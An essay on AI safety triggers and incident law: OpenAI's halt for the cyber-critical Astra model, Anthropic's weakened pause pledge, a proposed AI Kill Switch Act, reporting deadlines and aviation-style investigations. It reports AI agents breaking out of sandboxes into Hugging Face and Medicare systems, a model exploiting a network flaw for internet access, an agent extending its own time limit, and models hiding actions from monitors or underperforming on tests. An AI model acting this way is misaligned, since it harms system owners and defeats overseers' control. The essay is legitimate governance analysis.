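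*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online post, proposes acting on the triggers that people would have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of the triggers it lists. The exercise is a useful check on whether people have become used to things that would once have shocked them. However, the author chose the triggers knowing what had happened since, and someone in 2020 might have chosen others. The triggers that companies actually wrote down are a fairer test.

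### OpenAI reaches its own trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. An internal group advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

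The Hugging Face break-in did not set off this trigger. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, one level below the threshold. The threshold also concerns what a model can do, while the break-in exposed a weak sandbox and agents that ignored their limits. OpenAI paused work anyway. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, on its latest models intended for release.

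The trigger became relevant on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI did not stop development altogether. By August 18, some training had resumed under stricter controls, many other jobs were still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold.

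OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. The rule required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards, and OpenAI listed new controls on the day it announced its suspicion. It also had some evidence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated version of the July test, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

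But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the model and approved its own safeguards, all within 25 days of the first announcement. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18 it was still planning that update, and no new version seems to have appeared before it declared Astra Critical. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for Critical safeguards to check the decision against.

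The changes OpenAI made to its research rules may matter more. It had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires this for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitor finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts several teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

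This is an if-then commitment in which stopping is the default. In June the default was to carry on, and staff let the hacking test continue despite an alarm. Under the new rule, the test could have continued only if someone had shown that the alarm was false. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

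### Promises that a company can rewrite

In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development or release if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause development, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Karnofsky had suggested that early commitments could include such an escape clause, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. That argument is fair, but the clause makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

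OpenAI also has an escape clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to rigorously confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

Companies have also held back when no law required it. On September 20 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a faulty network setting during training and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as it disclosed in November. The Wall Street Journal reported later in September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the decision to hold the model back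 and the company's use of "safety cases", written arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage.

Shelving a model that was nearly ready must have been expensive, so it is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can change what the company does. But OpenAI had not announced which result would count as a failure. It may have followed a trigger set in advance, or its managers may have made a sensible decision after seeing the results. We can't count on them to make the same decision when a competitor is about to overtake them.

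Anthropic promised more restraint in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company was taking voluntarily. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, lists several of these steps. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one. It also wanted Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

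The critic's main objection is that only Anthropic's own records show either the original start date or the delay. The critic otherwise distrusts the company, but believes it did delay something because it had already mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

On November 30 OpenAI asked for industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model. One proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not specify a number, a date or an enforcer, so the proposal is not yet an if-then commitment.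 OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind, and cites what it lost by pausing in September.

A trigger that its author can revise is still better than none. OpenAI's framework had made the company plan for a model like Astra, and probably made it harder to keep quiet about one. Revising a trigger can also be sensible, since companies have learned a lot about testing since 2023. But a company invites suspicion when it revises a trigger after seeing a result it doesn't like. It could avoid that suspicion by applying a weaker rule only to models it starts training after the change.

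### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law can take the decision away from the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which has not passed, would cover companies that offer others AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

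After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described this as a power over models that the government considers too dangerous, but the bill is narrower because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records. It could be fined up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

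The bill also settles what happens if officials fail to decide. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could still go to a federal appeals court.

The bill's definition of an incident is its weakest part. It covers cases where a system hides its actions from a monitor, interferes with an instruction to shut down, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. But these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) The July break-in began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue it had nothing to report.

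The government could reply that the exercise stopped being a test when the agents entered a real company's servers. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". It is also unclear whether the bill covers a research model that a company never offers to anyone, like the one behind most of the July agents.

The definition could also catch trivial events. A commercial system that extended its own time limit without permission, as Sakana's "AI scientist" tried to do in 2024, might count as a loss of control. Developers need some exemption for tests, or they would have to report every fault that testers deliberately uncovered. A better exemption would end as soon as an agent touched a machine outside the test.

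The copy of the bill on a sponsor's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, though people often describe the bill as a response to it. The earlier drafting helps explain why the bill fits the break-in so badly. The U.S. House lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June.

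### Eighty-four days

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice 84 days later. Officials who don't know about an intrusion can't look for copied data, repair the weakness or check whether anyone else has used it.

California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules.

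In both places, as in the Kill Switch Act, the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. If a 15-day deadline had been counted from the intrusion itself, Australia would have heard 69 days sooner. With 15 days from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by day 24 if it had taken nine days to notice the intrusion, as it did with Hugging Face. If it had noticed only on day 75, while searching old records, it would have had until day 90, which is later than Australia actually heard. A deadline can shorten the time between discovery and reporting, but to shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to make developers keep good records and search them.

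The report also has to reach the right people. California's law sends it to a state office and Europe's to the European Commission, but neither guarantees that a ministry in Canberra would be told. The Kill Switch Act would send it to Washington and exempt it from freedom-of-information laws. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the developer to tell the owner of any system its agents enter. They would also have to make sure that an intrusion counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, as with the July break-in.

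### Learning from air crashes

Deadlines make companies report what happened, but not necessarily why. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes the probable cause. It is independent of the regulator, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Manufacturers help with technical questions under its supervision. Nobody can use its official findings as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" on this model in 2017.

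The National Transportation Safety Board can't make rules, but when it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has to reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. A similar duty to respond to findings about AI incidents would prevent an agency from ignoring a finding until the public forgot it. The agency could still refuse, but people could argue with its reasons.

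Aviation also has a system for mistakes that didn't cause an accident. Pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. A similar system for AI could encourage developers to report escapes that did no damage, though it shouldn't protect a company that ignored repeated warnings.

A plane crash leaves wreckage that investigators can collect, but most of the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's computers and may be easy to delete. An AI board would therefore need the power to preserve records immediately, rather than only after an emergency order, as under the Kill Switch Act. Even good investigations don't guarantee action. Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings a month after the Lion Air crash of 2018, but the 737 MAX kept flying until a second crash.

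### What can go wrong with a trigger

A trigger can measure the wrong thing. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold has the same weakness as the threshold in California's vetoed bill, since a dangerous model may be cheap to train. The Act partly deals with this by requiring Homeland Security to update the definitions every year. A government could also add a trigger based on behaviour, such as an agent entering someone else's system, which would apply however little the model cost to train.

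Companies can also game a trigger. They might label risky work as structured testing, or train a model to do well on a test they know is coming. Surprise tests by outsiders would help with both problems. A model might also perform worse in a test than it could in real use. OpenAI's framework addresses this by assuming the highest ability the model could plausibly be hiding. But a company that fears the result may look less hard for problems, so a law should punish hiding an incident more severely than having one.

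People also dispute whether the event has happened. OpenAI avoided a long dispute in August by acting when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, instead of waiting for proof. That approach needs limits. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, in which case a strict version would stop every model. A workable rule would name the tests in advance, state how convincing the results must be, and give the final decision to someone other than the developer.

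The most serious objection is that governments may fix the rules too early. Karnofsky himself expects many of today's tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a rule, but if they are deadlocked, a good rule can lapse by accident. In September 2025, an American law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired because Congress had not renewed it, and Congress revived it in November.

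Legislators therefore have to choose what happens if they do nothing. If a divided committee has a 10 percent chance each month of reaching a decision on a reporting rule, there is a 28 percent chance that it still hasn't decided after a year. When the rule needs the committee's approval, that delay blocks it. If the rule instead takes effect after a year unless the committee rejects it, opponents have to win a vote to stop it.

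Congress has used such a default to close military bases, though hardly any member wanted to lose one in their own district. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days, which Congress never did. The method worked partly because members had agreed to it before they knew which bases would be on the list. A government could similarly adopt an AI trigger before anyone knows which company will set it off.

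Public triggers can fail too. In 2011 Congress passed automatic spending cuts that were meant to be unpleasant enough to make the parties agree on a better plan. They didn't agree, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress voted several times to soften them. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, a legislature can rewrite its own promises, but its members have to vote on the change in public.
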